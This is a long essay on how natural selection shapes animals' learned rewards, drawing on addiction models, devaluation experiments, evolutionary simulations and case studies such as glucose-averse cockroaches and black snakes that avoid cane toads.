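Here b is the amount of some behaviour in a recurring situation, p is the amount of the fitness predictor, and β is the slope of fitness against p. A second term covers all other changes in behaviour.

Suppose a pigeon pecks for 1, 2, 3 and 4 minutes in four sessions and gets 2, 3, 5 and 6 grams of food. The covariance between pecking time and food is 11.75 − 2.5 × 4 = 1.75. If each gram adds 0.1 to the pigeon's fitness, selection raises its average pecking by 0.175 minutes. If the pigeon had received 4 grams in every session however much it pecked, the covariance would be zero and its average pecking would not change. Pecking that produces a tone increases if the tone predicts food, because food predicts fitness. The tone loses this effect if it stops predicting food.

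The pigeon can learn from experience how its pecking covaries with food, but it can't learn β, because it has too few offspring to measure how a gram of food affects its fitness. The equation therefore describes a real pigeon only if selection has already made the pigeon's innate response to food about as strong as β requires.

That assumption is explicit in earlier work by Borgstede, *An evolutionary model of reinforcer value* (2020). He asks what reinforcer value would have to be if learning maximised it and natural selection maximised fitness at the same time. His answer is that the value of a little more time spent on a behaviour equals the effect of that extra time on fitness:

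r(b) = ∂W/∂b

In his numerical example, an animal divides its time between two patches. One has plenty of poor food, and the other has scarce food that does more for survival. The more time the animal spends in a patch, the less extra food it gets there, and each extra unit of food adds less to survival. Under the matching law, which says that animals divide their time in proportion to the food they get, the animal would spend 80% of its time in the first patch. If its reinforcer values track fitness, it spends only 58.5% there. An experimenter who only counted pellets could wrongly conclude that the animal was failing to maximise, because the experimenter did not measure the food's contribution to survival, which the animal was maximising.

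Borgstede limits the result to the environments in which the species evolved and leaves out effects on relatives. He acknowledges doubts about whether animals maximise reinforcement at all. So the result describes the reinforcement a well-adapted animal would have, but does not show that any animal has it. Borgstede and Anselme say that their law is a mathematical identity and makes no testable predictions without a model of a particular situation.

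In an orchard of sweet fruit with hardly any nourishment, more sweetness adds almost nothing to a bat's fitness, so β is close to zero and, according to the law, selection accounts for almost none of the bat's learning. But the bat still learns to visit the orchard. If β instead takes its value from ancestral environments, where sweet fruit was nourishing, the equation describes the bat's learning well but no longer implies that the learning raises the bat's fitness.

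### Habits

A learned value can become outdated when the outcome changes while the animal is doing something else. In a devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then gives it the same food away from the lever and makes it ill afterward, repeating this until the rat refuses the food. The rat then gets the lever back with the feeder disconnected, so it can act only on what it already knows.

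A rat that presses a lever in order to get food should press less once it no longer likes the food. In a 1982 experiment by the psychologist C. D. Adams, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses did press less. Rats that had made 500 had formed a habit, and they went on pressing about as much as rats that still liked the food.

The updating rule explains the habit. Illness lowered the value of the food, but the rat had not pressed the lever since, so no prediction error had lowered the value of pressing. The less practised rats must have used more than a stored value, perhaps by thinking ahead from the lever to the food and finding they no longer wanted it.

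A habit of this kind lasts only until the rat tastes the food again. If the experimenter reconnects the feeder, pressing brings food that the rat now finds disgusting, and the errors turn negative. Long practice does not reliably produce such habits, at least in people. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to create them by training people for longer.

### Animals that follow the signal and miss the food

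Some animals keep behaving in ways that lose them food. Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who ran an animal-training business in Arkansas, described cases of this in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961). They taught a raccoon to put coins in a container for food. It managed one coin fairly well, but when it had two, it rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the container for seconds or even minutes, even though this only delayed its meal.

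Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank. After some weeks they began to drop the coins, push them along with their snouts and toss them in the air. One pig became so slow that it took about ten minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it did not get enough to eat. Making the pig hungrier did not solve the problem. Pigs root for their food, and raccoons rub and wash theirs. The Brelands concluded that trained behaviour drifts towards what a species does by instinct.

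One explanation is that the coins had come to predict food, and the animals had started to treat them like food. Pigeons do something similar. If a small disc lights up for a few seconds before food arrives, they start to peck it, although pecking has no effect on the food. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams changed the arrangement so that a peck cancelled the food. Many of their pigeons kept pecking and lost a large share of their meals.

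Food still controlled the value of the light. A pigeon that pecked on every trial would get no food, and the light would lose its value. But when the pigeon holds back, food arrives and restores some of that value. Suppose the chance of a peck equals the light's value, and food is worth 1. The light's value then settles around 0.5, where the pigeon pecks on half of the trials and loses half of its food. That value is an accurate prediction, since food follows the light half of the time. But the pigeon still pecks too often, because its inherited tendency to peck at signs of food outweighs the effect of losing food.

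A cue's attraction may also depend on the animal's current state, as well as on what it has learned. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) models the "magnet-like" pull of cues that predict reward. In the model, the brain generates this pull each time the animal meets the cue by combining past learning with current state. The same cue could therefore attract a hungry rat more than a full one before either had learned anything new about it.

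### Drugs that act on the learning signal

Some drugs interfere with prediction errors, which still work in rats with habits and pigeons that peck at lights. Cocaine raises dopamine directly, and nicotine and heroin raise it indirectly. If a burst of dopamine acts as a positive prediction error, the brain responds to each dose as if it were better than expected, no matter how well the animal has learned to expect it.

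Redish built this into temporal-difference learning. In his model a drug gives an ordinary reward, R, which the animal can learn to predict, and a dopamine surge, D, which it cannot. The error on taking the drug is whichever of these is larger:

usual error + D, or D alone

The error can therefore never fall below D, so every dose of the drug raises the value by at least the learning rate times D. With a natural reward, the error shrinks to zero as the value becomes accurate, and learning stops.

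In one simulation, Redish set R to 1 and D to only 0.025. The table uses these numbers with a learning rate of 0.5 and no discounting. As in his model, the agent chooses each option with probability proportional to its value.

| Number of uses | Value of natural reward | Value of drug | Chance of choosing the drug over an alternative worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 34% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.18 | 52% |
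| 500 | 1.00 | 7.18 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 13.43 | 87% |

After six uses, the agent values the drug as much as any other reward of its size. Each further use adds 0.0125 to that value, and after 1,000 uses the agent usually chooses the drug over a reward twice as large. The value no longer estimates the reward to come, because it keeps rising even though the drug is no better than it was at first and the agent is no more sensitive to it.

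Redish contrasts this with the economists Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, in which an addict maximises utility over time but cares less about the distant benefits of quitting than about the immediate cost. He argues that their theory predicts drug use should respond to price about as much as the use of natural rewards does. In his simulations, raising the cost reduced choices of the natural reward almost twice as steeply as choices of the drug, and the gap grew with experience. He suggests that this may explain why vouchers for staying off drugs help addicts but often do not work completely, and he expects them to work best early on.

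The model also predicts two dopamine responses in an experienced user, one to a cue for the drug and another to the drug itself. For a fully expected natural reward, only the cue should produce a response. Phillips and colleagues had already found both responses in rats trained to associate a light and sound with cocaine. Their finding fits the model, but it is weaker support than if Redish had predicted it before the result was known.

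Redish's prediction about blocking was riskier. Blocking happens because an already expected reward leaves no error from which to learn about an added cue. Cocaine should always produce an error, so he predicted that it would not show blocking. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in 2007. One group of rats heard a tone with every dose of cocaine, and another group had no signal. Both groups then got the tone and a light together with each dose. Later, only the rats without the earlier tone training would work to turn on the light. For the other rats, the tone had blocked learning about the light, contrary to the prediction.

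Another problem is that most rats do not come to prefer cocaine to everything else. In a 2007 experiment, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. The great majority chose the sweet water, including rats that had been taking increasing amounts of cocaine. If cocaine's value grew without limit, enough experience with it should eventually have led the rats to choose it instead.

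Redish thought it highly unlikely that values grow without limit, because the brain adjusts to repeated doses. In another version of the model, dopamine becomes 1% less effective with each dose. In the example above, the surges could then add at most 1.25 in total to the drug's value, so a good enough alternative would always be chosen over the drug. Surges that fade with use would also allow some blocking. But the faster they fade, the less they can explain why drug use becomes compulsive.

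The experiments count against a surge that never weakens. They leave open whether drugs inflate learned values to a lesser degree, and whether this is the main cause of addiction. Redish never claimed it was the only cause, and *A unified framework for addiction* (2008), which he wrote with Jensen and Johnson, attributes addiction more broadly to vulnerabilities in how the brain makes decisions. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (2025) raises the more basic objection that models which treat addiction as a compulsion caused by faulty prediction errors may not match what people with addictions experience.

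### Hijacked, or a new goal?

Researchers also disagree about what would make an addiction a malfunction. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) calls the definition of addiction elusive. Early definitions treated it as a lack of will, and later ones as a disease. Calling a reward system "hijacked" assumes that it had a different goal, and it's not obvious what that goal was.

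In a debate on this question in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, an article by John and colleagues discussed proxy failure, in which a system pursues a measurable proxy at the expense of its real goal. They described the brain's goal as the organism's "fitness, utility, or wellbeing" and reward signals as the proxy, and treated addiction as a case where the proxy fails.

In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, a commentary on the article, Ainslie (2024) replies that natural selection is too slow for fitness to determine people's goals within a lifetime, so reward must do so. He adds that the same reward process drives both addictions and healthy choices. He proposes calling a reward a hijacker only if the preference for it is temporary. A reward that people stably prefer, he argues, differs from an ordinary goal only, perhaps, in eventually reducing fitness.

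One source of temporary preferences is hyperbolic discounting, in which rewards gain value steeply as they get close. This produces the reversal of choice described earlier, so a man may plan to stay sober at a party but drink once the glass is in front of him. Another possible source, according to Ainslie, is a burst of appetite that people fail to anticipate, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food.

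Ainslie's test fits people who keep trying to quit, but it gives an odd result for Redish's model. The simulated addict's preference for the drug grows steadily and never reverses, so by Ainslie's test the drug has become an ordinary goal, even though the addict values it at more than ten times the reward it delivers. A stable preference can therefore rest on an inaccurate value, so accuracy needs a separate test. A lifelong stamp collector passes both tests if she enjoys stamps as much as she expects to. The planner who gives in to a drink fails Ainslie's test even if he knows exactly how much he will enjoy it.

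Accuracy is the more useful test of the link between learned and innate reward, because it shows whether experience is still correcting the learned value. Ainslie's test shows whether a person's preferences at different times agree. Neither measures whether the goal is good for fitness. The bat that likes sweet but unnourishing fruit passes both, since its preference is stable and the fruit is as sweet as it expects.

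Ainslie also thinks human rewards depend less on outside events than most theories suppose. People can get reward from a belief, such as that Matisse painted the picture on their wall, even if the belief predicts nothing else rewarding. He compares such beliefs to paper currencies, which keep their value only if people cannot print more at will. A belief has to stand out from the many others a person could invent, perhaps because an expert endorses it or because it explains a great deal. If he is right, some learned rewards could last for years without any food, warmth or company to support them. But his short commentary reports no experiment on this point, and the pleasure of believing still has to come from an evaluator that the person inherited.

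A tone loses value when the expected food doesn't follow it, and nausea can break a habit, because an inherited evaluator responds to the missing food and to the nausea. But no evaluator responds to the absence of a descendant. Ainslie's example is birth control, which can improve people's lives while reducing the number of their children. As long as sex remains as pleasant as a couple expects, having fewer children produces no prediction error, so their learned values don't change.

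## Why badly misaligned learning tends to be selected out

Only selection, acting over generations on inherited differences between evaluators, could correct an innate reward that leads animals away from reproduction. Batali and Grundy argue that an animal whose evaluator favours harmful actions will tend to perform them, and so will be less likely to pass on its genes, including those for the evaluator. They infer that animals that learn are under strong selection to have accurate evaluators.

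How strong the selection is varies a great deal from case to case. The argument needs five premises:

1. Evaluators differ between animals, and offspring inherit some of the difference.
2. The difference changes what the animals learn to do.
3. The change in behaviour changes how many offspring they leave.
4. Conditions last long enough for the same evaluators to keep doing badly.
5. The effect on reproduction is large enough to outweigh chance.

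If all five hold, evaluators that steer animals worse than the available alternatives become rarer.

### How long it takes

Suppose a variant of some gene makes the evaluator slightly worse, and each copy lowers its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction s. In every generation, the ratio of harmful copies to normal ones shrinks by a factor of 1 − s, so after t generations

ratio = starting ratio × (1 − s)^t

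If the variant has a fitness disadvantage of s, it takes ln 99 / −ln(1 − s) generations, or roughly 4.6/s, to fall from 50% of the population to 1%, because its ratio to the rest of the population must drop from 1 to 1/99. This is about 460 generations for a disadvantage of 1% and about 46,000 for one of 0.01%.

Harmful variants decline slowly once they are rare, so they can linger at low frequency for a long time. By the Price equation, the change in each generation depends on how much the population still varies. A variant with a 1% disadvantage falls by about a quarter of a percentage point per generation when half the population has it, but by only about a hundredth of a point when one animal in a hundred has it.

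Chance matters too, because animals with identical genes leave different numbers of offspring. It matters more in small populations, where good and bad luck average out less. Geneticists measure the influence of chance by effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which chance would matter as much as in the real one. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay that compares evolution with the training of neural networks, gives the rule of thumb that selection prevails over chance when the selection coefficient, s, times the effective size is at least 1. For an effective size of 10,000, the threshold for s is 0.01%. Diploid animals carry two copies of each gene, so a common alternative counts gene copies instead of animals, which halves the threshold to 0.005%.

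Neither figure marks a sharp boundary. A standard formula from the geneticist Motoo Kimura gives the chance that a single new copy of a harmful variant eventually takes over the whole population. Compared with the chance for a variant that has no effect, it is S/(e^S − 1), where S is four times the effective size times s. For an effective size of 10,000:

| Disadvantage per copy | Generations to fall from 50% to 1%, ignoring chance | Chance of taking over, compared with a neutral variant |
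|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 7% |
| 0.005% | 92,000 | 31% |
| 0.001% | 460,000 | 81% |

### Where the premises fail

The disadvantage of a bad evaluator is the product of several factors. Suppose a variant gives bats a stronger liking for a sweet fruit that has little nourishment, and one bat in ten lives near an orchard of it. Near an orchard, a bat with the variant spends an extra 5% of its feeding time there, and each 1% of feeding time it wastes reduces its number of offspring by 0.4%. The average disadvantage is then 0.1 × 5 × 0.4%, or 0.2%, and the variant takes about 2,300 generations to fall from 50% to 1%. If a generation lasts five years, that is more than 11,000 years.

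If only one bat in a thousand lived near such an orchard, the disadvantage would be 0.002%. A new copy of the variant would then be about two-thirds as likely to take over as a neutral one. The liking would do as much harm to the bats that met the fruit, but there would be too few of them for selection to have much effect. The product also shrinks if the evaluator barely affects what an animal learns, or if a mistake does the animal little harm, as in Kanagawa and Doya's worlds where food was easy to find.

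Changing conditions can cancel out the effects of selection. If a gene variant that creates a taste for some food reduces the number of offspring by 1% for 100 generations and then, after the climate shifts, increases it by 1% for the next 100, the variant would fall from 50% of gene copies to 27% and then climb back to almost exactly 50%. Even at its lowest point, the harmful variant would still be common.

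Variation may also be missing. If every bat has the same poor evaluator, selection has nothing to act on until a mutation produces a better one. Suppose that happens to one gene copy in a million per generation, and that the better variant has a 1% advantage. A population of 10,000 bats carries 20,000 copies, so the mutation arises about once every 50 generations. By Haldane's result, it has only a 2% chance of establishing itself each time, so a successful one comes along about every 2,500 generations. It then needs roughly another 1,000 to reach half the population. (If no single mutation can produce a better evaluator, the wait may be far longer.)

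### Beating the available rivals

Even if all the premises hold, it follows only that an evaluator becomes less common when it does worse than its rivals. An evaluator that has lasted a million years may still be poor if none of the alternatives that arose were better.

Selection also acts on the whole learner. In the earlier model of when learning spreads, the improvement in an animal's choices, averaged over its life, was (1 − f)(q − p). Suppose inborn behaviour is right half the time (p = 0.5). An animal with a very good evaluator (q = 0.9) that needs half its life to learn from it improves its choices by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. An animal with a worse evaluator (q = 0.8) that needs only a fifth of its life improves them by 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If learning's other effects on fitness are the same for both, the animal with the worse evaluator leaves more offspring.

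A harmful reward can also persist because it comes with a useful one. Suppose a new liking for sweetness raises a bat's expected offspring by 3% because it leads to figs, and lowers them by 1% because it leads to worthless fruit. The liking spreads because its net effect is a gain of about 2%. A bat that liked only the figs would do better, but it would have to tell the two fruits apart. If they taste the same and the bat has no other evaluator that responds to the difference, no adjustment to its liking for sweetness will remove the harm and keep the benefit.

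### Learning with death as the teacher

According to Kevin Kelly's book *Out of Control*, the computer scientist David Ackley set out to find what he called the "dumbest, least informative teacher as possible" and settled on death. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman asked whether animals could learn if natural selection were their only source of feedback.

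Their simulated agents moved around a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Predators could kill them, they died if they ran out of energy, and they could reproduce once they had stored enough. The experimenters assigned no fitness scores. Like Batali and Grundy's simplest learners, each agent inherited an evaluation network that stayed fixed for life and an action network that changed with learning. After each move, the agent compared the evaluation network's score for its new situation with the score for the previous one. It became more likely to repeat moves that raised the score and less likely to repeat those that lowered it.

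Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long populations lasted before extinction when they could both learn and evolve, only learn, or only evolve. Populations that did both lasted longest, those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original study gave no confidence intervals or statistical tests and left out many settings, including the learning rates. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps:

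| Agents | Average survival of the population, in steps | Populations still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Neither (fixed random networks) | 905 | 133 |
| Neither (random walk) | 864 | 132 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The three original conditions rank in the same order, and with so many trials chance is unlikely to explain it. But inheritance added only about 60 steps to what learning achieved alone, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. The 2,000-step cap may partly explain these results, since it leaves selection little time to improve anything. It also prevents measuring how much longer the best populations would have lasted.

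Surprisingly, populations that relied on learning alone outlasted those with fixed networks by about 110 steps, even though their agents inherited nothing from successful parents and so selection had not built up good evaluators. This may be because an agent loses health each time it walks into a wall. If its evaluator happens to score health positively, it will try something else, while an agent with a fixed network may keep walking into the wall until it dies. A population also survives as long as any of its members do, so a few agents that happen to have good evaluators may be enough to sustain it.

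The form of the learner mattered more than inheritance. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of soft if-then rules, populations that both learned and evolved lasted 202 steps longer. Rule-based agents that only learned outlasted neural agents that did both. So an agent's success in this world is poor evidence of how good its evaluator is.

### When good behaviour becomes inborn

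Ackley and Littman also let one successful population run far beyond their original time limit and looked at the genes that affected how agents behaved near food. Mutation constantly adds variation and selection removes harmful variants, so genes that vary little across a population are probably under selection.

In the early generations, the genes for evaluating food stayed fairly constant, while those for the inborn response to food varied. Later this reversed. Early agents apparently had to learn to approach food, and could do so only if their evaluators scored being near it as good. Their descendants approached food from birth, so how they evaluated it mattered less.

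Ackley and Littman interpreted the change as a version of the Baldwin effect, the shift from learned to inborn behaviour that Baldwin had predicted. Hinton and Nowlan's 1987 simulation shows why learning can help evolution. Each of their networks had 20 connections that could be on, off or left open to learning, and only one of the 2²⁰ possible settings was useful. A network with no open connections gained nothing unless it had exactly the right setting. A network with ten open connections and the other ten correct could make 1,000 random guesses at the open ones, which gave it about a 62% chance of finding the answer. Networks that were nearly right therefore did better than those that were far off, so selection could improve them step by step.

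Learning can also slow evolution down. A network with two connections left to learn needs only about four guesses on average to get both right, so having them correct from birth saves it very little. Good learning can therefore weaken selection against flaws in inborn behaviour.

Good inborn behaviour can also protect a poor evaluator from selection, because an agent whose action network already does the right thing gains little from being able to learn it. Ackley and Littman called this effect shielding and linked it to their population's eventual extinction. They linked the population's long success before that to the Baldwin effect.

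The formula above shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an animal with a good evaluator makes 95% of its choices correctly after spending a fifth of its life learning, while an animal with a useless evaluator never improves on its inborn behaviour. If inborn behaviour is right half the time, the good evaluator raises the lifetime average share of correct choices by 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. If inborn behaviour is right 94% of the time, the increase is only 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Selection for the good evaluator is then 45 times weaker, and mutations that damage the evaluator can build up.

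Shielding does not protect every bad evaluator. Suppose an evaluator scored food as bad, and learning from it reduced correct choices from 94% to 50%. The animal would lose 0.8 × 0.44 = 0.35, almost as much as an animal with poor inborn behaviour lost from a useless evaluator. Selection would act strongly against that evaluator unless learning was too slow or too weak to override the inborn behaviour. So shielding mainly lets evaluators drift if they have little effect on behaviour in current conditions. These evaluators may start to matter if conditions change and the inborn behaviour stops working, because the animals then have to learn again from evaluators that selection has not maintained.

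The long run involved a single population, so it shows that an evaluator can decay in this way, but not how often populations die out because of it. It also doesn't show how much earlier learning contributed to the inherited responses.

### Flies that learned to avoid a bitter taste

Selection can also act quickly on learning in real animals. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept fly populations for 51 generations in conditions that favoured learning. The flies could lay eggs on orange or pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical. Several hours later, the researchers offered both flavours without quinine. The conditions favoured flies that still avoided the previously bitter flavour.

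Within 20 generations these populations became much better at the task, and they also did better on several other learning tasks. Such rapid change requires much stronger selection than in the examples above. If a single variant had caused it by going from 10% to 90% of the population, that variant would have needed an advantage of about 25% per generation. Many genes probably contributed, but selection in the experiment was still far stronger than selection against a disadvantage of 0.01%.

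These results are good evidence that flies vary genetically in how well they learn, and that selection can act on this variation. They are weaker evidence about evaluators, because the flies presumably disliked bitterness from the start and selection improved how they used that dislike. An experiment on evaluators would have to select some populations for seeking a taste and others for avoiding it, then check whether the taste itself had become more or less rewarding.

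An experiment by Dunlap and Stephens comes a little closer, because it concerned which associations flies learn. According to *Origins of Knowledge*, they paired a bad taste with either a colour or an odour for dozens of generations, and found that the reliability of such pairings in a population's past shaped what its descendants learned. Rats have similar biases. They connect a taste with sickness more easily than with an electric shock, and a light or sound with a shock more easily than with sickness. Such biases help keep learning useful, since an animal with a good evaluator can still learn the wrong thing if it credits the wrong cue.

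Better learning also had drawbacks. The New York Times (2008) reported one test in which about half of the fast-learning flies survived, compared with 80% of ordinary flies. If that difference recurred in every generation and nothing offset it, fast learners would fall from half the population to 1% in about ten generations. The fast learners also lived 15% shorter lives on average, and flies bred for long life were up to 40% worse at learning. When Tadeusz Kawecki's group kept flies on very poor food for over 30 generations, the flies adapted to the food but their learning got worse.

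In another experiment, Mery and Kawecki gave some of their fast-learning flies a learning task every day and found that using the ability itself reduced fitness. In *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, Kawecki suggests that such trade-offs may be one reason flies have not evolved to learn as well as they could. Selection can therefore remove learning that guides animals well if the harm to fitness outweighs the benefit.

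The fly experiments also bear on the Baldwin effect. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) asked whether learning would evolve even in a constant environment, where the same choice is always best and an inborn preference might seem sufficient. Kawecki reports that experimental evolution in flies provided the first direct evidence that learning speeds up genetic change in some circumstances and slows it in others.

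### A slow test and a fast learner

Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes many systems as having two levels. A fast inner process learns from plentiful feedback that may be misleading. A slow outer process, such as death or bankruptcy, gives very little feedback, but that feedback is about the outcome that matters. In animals, the inner process is learning from reward and the outer process is natural selection.

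The outer test gives too little information to guide individual decisions. Branwen imagines a business owner whose only feedback is whether the business goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions, receives one bit of information about all of them, and can't tell whether the accountant or the location was to blame. A manager who watches daily sales can learn much faster, but could also learn to raise sales in a way that eventually ruins the company.

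Branwen's closest parallel to the evolution of rewards is a 2018 experiment by Max Jaderberg and colleagues, in which 30 artificial agents played capture the flag in a video game. Within matches, each agent learned from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect many of these rewards and still lose, for instance by neglecting its teammates. After each set of matches, the researchers replaced agents that won less with altered copies of those that won more, and the alterations included changes to the internal rewards. According to Branwen, if learning within agents goes wrong, selection among them eventually corrects it by changing how they learn or by replacing them with more successful lineages.

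Recovery of this kind depends on copying. Branwen argues that companies do not evolve in this sense, even though they vary and many fail, because a successful company cannot make a faithful copy of itself. Bankruptcy removes some of the worst companies, but better ones do not steadily accumulate. He thinks that, apart from gains from new technology, an average company is little more efficient than one of 50 years ago. Without copying, an outer test only enforces a minimum standard, and even that can take decades, as the slow decline of the retailer Sears shows.

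Animals pass on their evaluators, and evolution can eliminate harmful ones through extinction even when there is no competition between variants. If a whole species shares a harmful reward, all its members do equally badly and no lineage gains on the others, but the population can still shrink. For example, a population of 10,000 in which each animal leaves an average of 0.99 successors falls to 100 in about 460 generations. A variant with a 1% disadvantage takes about as long to fall from 50% to 1% of a population.

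Individual success is no guarantee against this either. *Out of Control* recounts that Ackley edited the genes of some well-adapted agents so that they could use resources their ancestors had missed. As individuals, the edited agents scored higher than any before them, but their populations were always smaller than those that had evolved naturally. Ackley doubted that these populations could last more than 300 generations. The book gives no figures for these runs, so they illustrate the point more than they test it.

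A declining population can recover if a better evaluator arises in time. Suppose the mutation occurs in one gene copy in a million, as assumed earlier, and animals with the better variant leave 1.01 successors each. Before the population of 10,000 disappears, about a million animals will have lived, carrying two million copies of the gene, so the mutation should arise about twice. Each time, it has about a 2% chance of becoming established, so the population has roughly a 4% chance of recovery. Otherwise, the harmful evaluator disappears only when the last animals that have it die.

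## What happens when a reward stops predicting fitness

Biologists have recorded several populations whose inherited preferences became harmful, with outcomes ranging from recovery within a few years to extinction. Such a population is in an evolutionary trap, where a response that raised fitness in ancestral environments lowers it after conditions change. Bats that flock to an orchard of sweet fruit with little nutritional value would be in one. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* describes two ways out of the trap for insects that lay their eggs in a newly arrived host whose defences their young cannot overcome. The insects can evolve to avoid the new host, or they can evolve physical traits that let their young survive in it.

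### Cockroaches that find glucose bitter

German cockroaches live only in and around buildings, where a taste for glucose normally leads them to food. In the mid-1980s pest controllers began using commercial baits that mixed an insecticide with sugars. The baits worked very well because every cockroach has to eat to grow or breed. By 1989, however, they were failing in parts of Florida.

Silverman recounts in *German cockroach bait aversion* how researchers found the reason. The baits still killed laboratory cockroaches, and the Florida cockroaches had no resistance to the insecticide, but they weren't eating the bait. The researchers left out the ingredients one at a time and found that the Florida cockroaches accepted the insecticide, oatmeal and preservatives but not the corn syrup. They were avoiding its glucose, but they still liked fructose.

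Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal (2013), in *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior*, traced glucose aversion in cockroaches to taste neurons in the mouthparts. In ordinary cockroaches, glucose and fructose excite a sugar-sensing neuron, and caffeine excites a bitter-sensing one. In averse cockroaches, glucose excites both neurons but also dampens the sugar neuron's response. Their responses to fructose and caffeine are normal. A mutation may have altered a receptor on the bitter neuron so that it binds glucose, or caused that neuron to produce the ordinary glucose receptor. The evidence slightly favours an altered receptor.

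Breeding experiments show that the cockroaches inherit the aversion. When researchers crossed purebred averse cockroaches with ordinary ones, all the offspring rejected glucose. When they crossed those offspring with each other, three quarters of the next generation rejected it, the ratio expected from a single dominant gene. They also crossed averse Florida cockroaches with a laboratory strain, then bred the descendants back to that strain for eight generations. The aversion persisted, even though only about 0.2% of the Florida cockroaches' other genes should have remained, apart from those close to the aversion gene. *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) reports that injecting large amounts of glucose into the averse cockroaches' bodies had no harmful effect, so they could not have learned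 the aversion from glucose making them ill.

The inherited change also altered what the cockroaches learned. In *Olfactory Learning Supports an Adaptive Sugar-Aversion Gustatory Phenotype in the German Cockroach*, Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2021) let groups of males visit a tube of glucose next to a smell of vanilla or chocolate. Ordinary cockroaches came to like the smell more, making it a learned reward, while glucose-averse ones learned to avoid it. After three one-hour sessions, the memory lasted at least three days. Because both strains had the same training, the difference is good evidence that the mutation changed the cockroaches' innate reward. A cockroach that has learned to avoid the smell of one bait may also avoid another bait that smells similar but contains no glucose.

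### How the aversion spread so fast

The Florida strain went through about 150 generations in the laboratory between 1989 and 2020, or about five a year. At that rate, the aversion became noticeable within roughly 20 generations of the first commercial baits. Selection could have been even faster. Suppose bait kills 90% of glucose-liking cockroaches before they breed and does no harm to any that carry the variant. If one cockroach in 1,000 carries it to begin with, the aversion spreads like this:

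| Generation | Share of cockroaches that reject glucose |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 76% |

The variant spreads quickly from the start because a single copy is enough to cause the aversion. If cockroaches needed two copies, almost none would benefit while the variant was rare.

The calculation assumes that the variant already existed. Wada-Katsumata and Schal (2024), in *Glucose aversion*, say that the variant's origin is unknown but that it may have evolved long ago, since some toxic plant chemicals contain glucose. In their group's survey, 7 of 19 populations contained averse cockroaches, from 0.5% of a Moscow strain to 30% of a Puerto Rican one. Silverman and Ross (1994), in *Behavioral resistance of field-collected German cockroaches*, studied cockroaches from places as far apart as Florida and South Korea. Those from places with a history of baiting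 avoided the bait, while strains that had never encountered it ate it and died. An old, rare variant would explain why the aversion appeared so quickly in so many places, but separate new mutations remain possible.

The aversion reduces fitness where there is no bait. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, started 48 caged populations, each with ten ordinary and ten averse cockroaches. If both types were equally fit, a quarter of later cockroaches should have liked glucose. After six months, the share was significantly higher in cages where all the food contained added glucose. After 12 months, it was higher on every diet, including those without added glucose. Mating may explain part of this, since ordinary females had more of their young with ordinary males.

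Courtship depends on sugar too. A male offers the female a sweet secretion, and she has to feed on it long enough for them to mate. An ordinary male's secretion contains glucose as well as maltose, which the female's saliva quickly turns into glucose. This tastes bitter to an averse female, so she often leaves. According to Wada-Katsumata and Schal's review, averse females mated with ordinary males about 50% of the time and with averse males more than 60% of the time. Averse males now produce a secretion with less glucose and maltose and more maltotriose, a sugar that saliva breaks down more slowly. The aversion had corrected one behaviour but disrupted courtship, and further evolution partly repaired that disruption.

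The aversion protects cockroaches from glucose baits but doesn't help them detect poison in general. Manufacturers responded by changing their recipes, and a cockroach that avoids glucose may still eat poison sweetened with fructose.

### Black snakes and cane toads

In 1935, people brought cane toads to Australia, which has no native toads. Cane toads carry a poison that attacks the heart. Red-bellied black snakes eat mainly frogs, and reports described massive declines in the snakes' numbers after the toads arrived. In *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) asked whether the surviving snake populations had adapted.

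Researchers collected 12 snakes from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and 12 from places that toads had not reached. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad on separate days, after removing the toad's main poison glands. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the snakes from toad-free places also ate the toad, but none of the snakes from places with toads did. If the two groups had been equally willing to eat toads, a difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4% of the time.

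Phillips and Shine tested whether snakes learn to avoid toads. They fed mice and an unfamiliar kind of lizard to 16 snakes from toad-free places, then gave each snake a mouse or lizard laced with toad poison at 65% of the dose that kills half of snakes. This dose more than halves a snake's speed for over a day. Afterwards, the snakes ate the same kind of prey as readily as before. Snakes from places with toads also resisted the poison better, and repeated small doses did not produce this resistance in other snakes.

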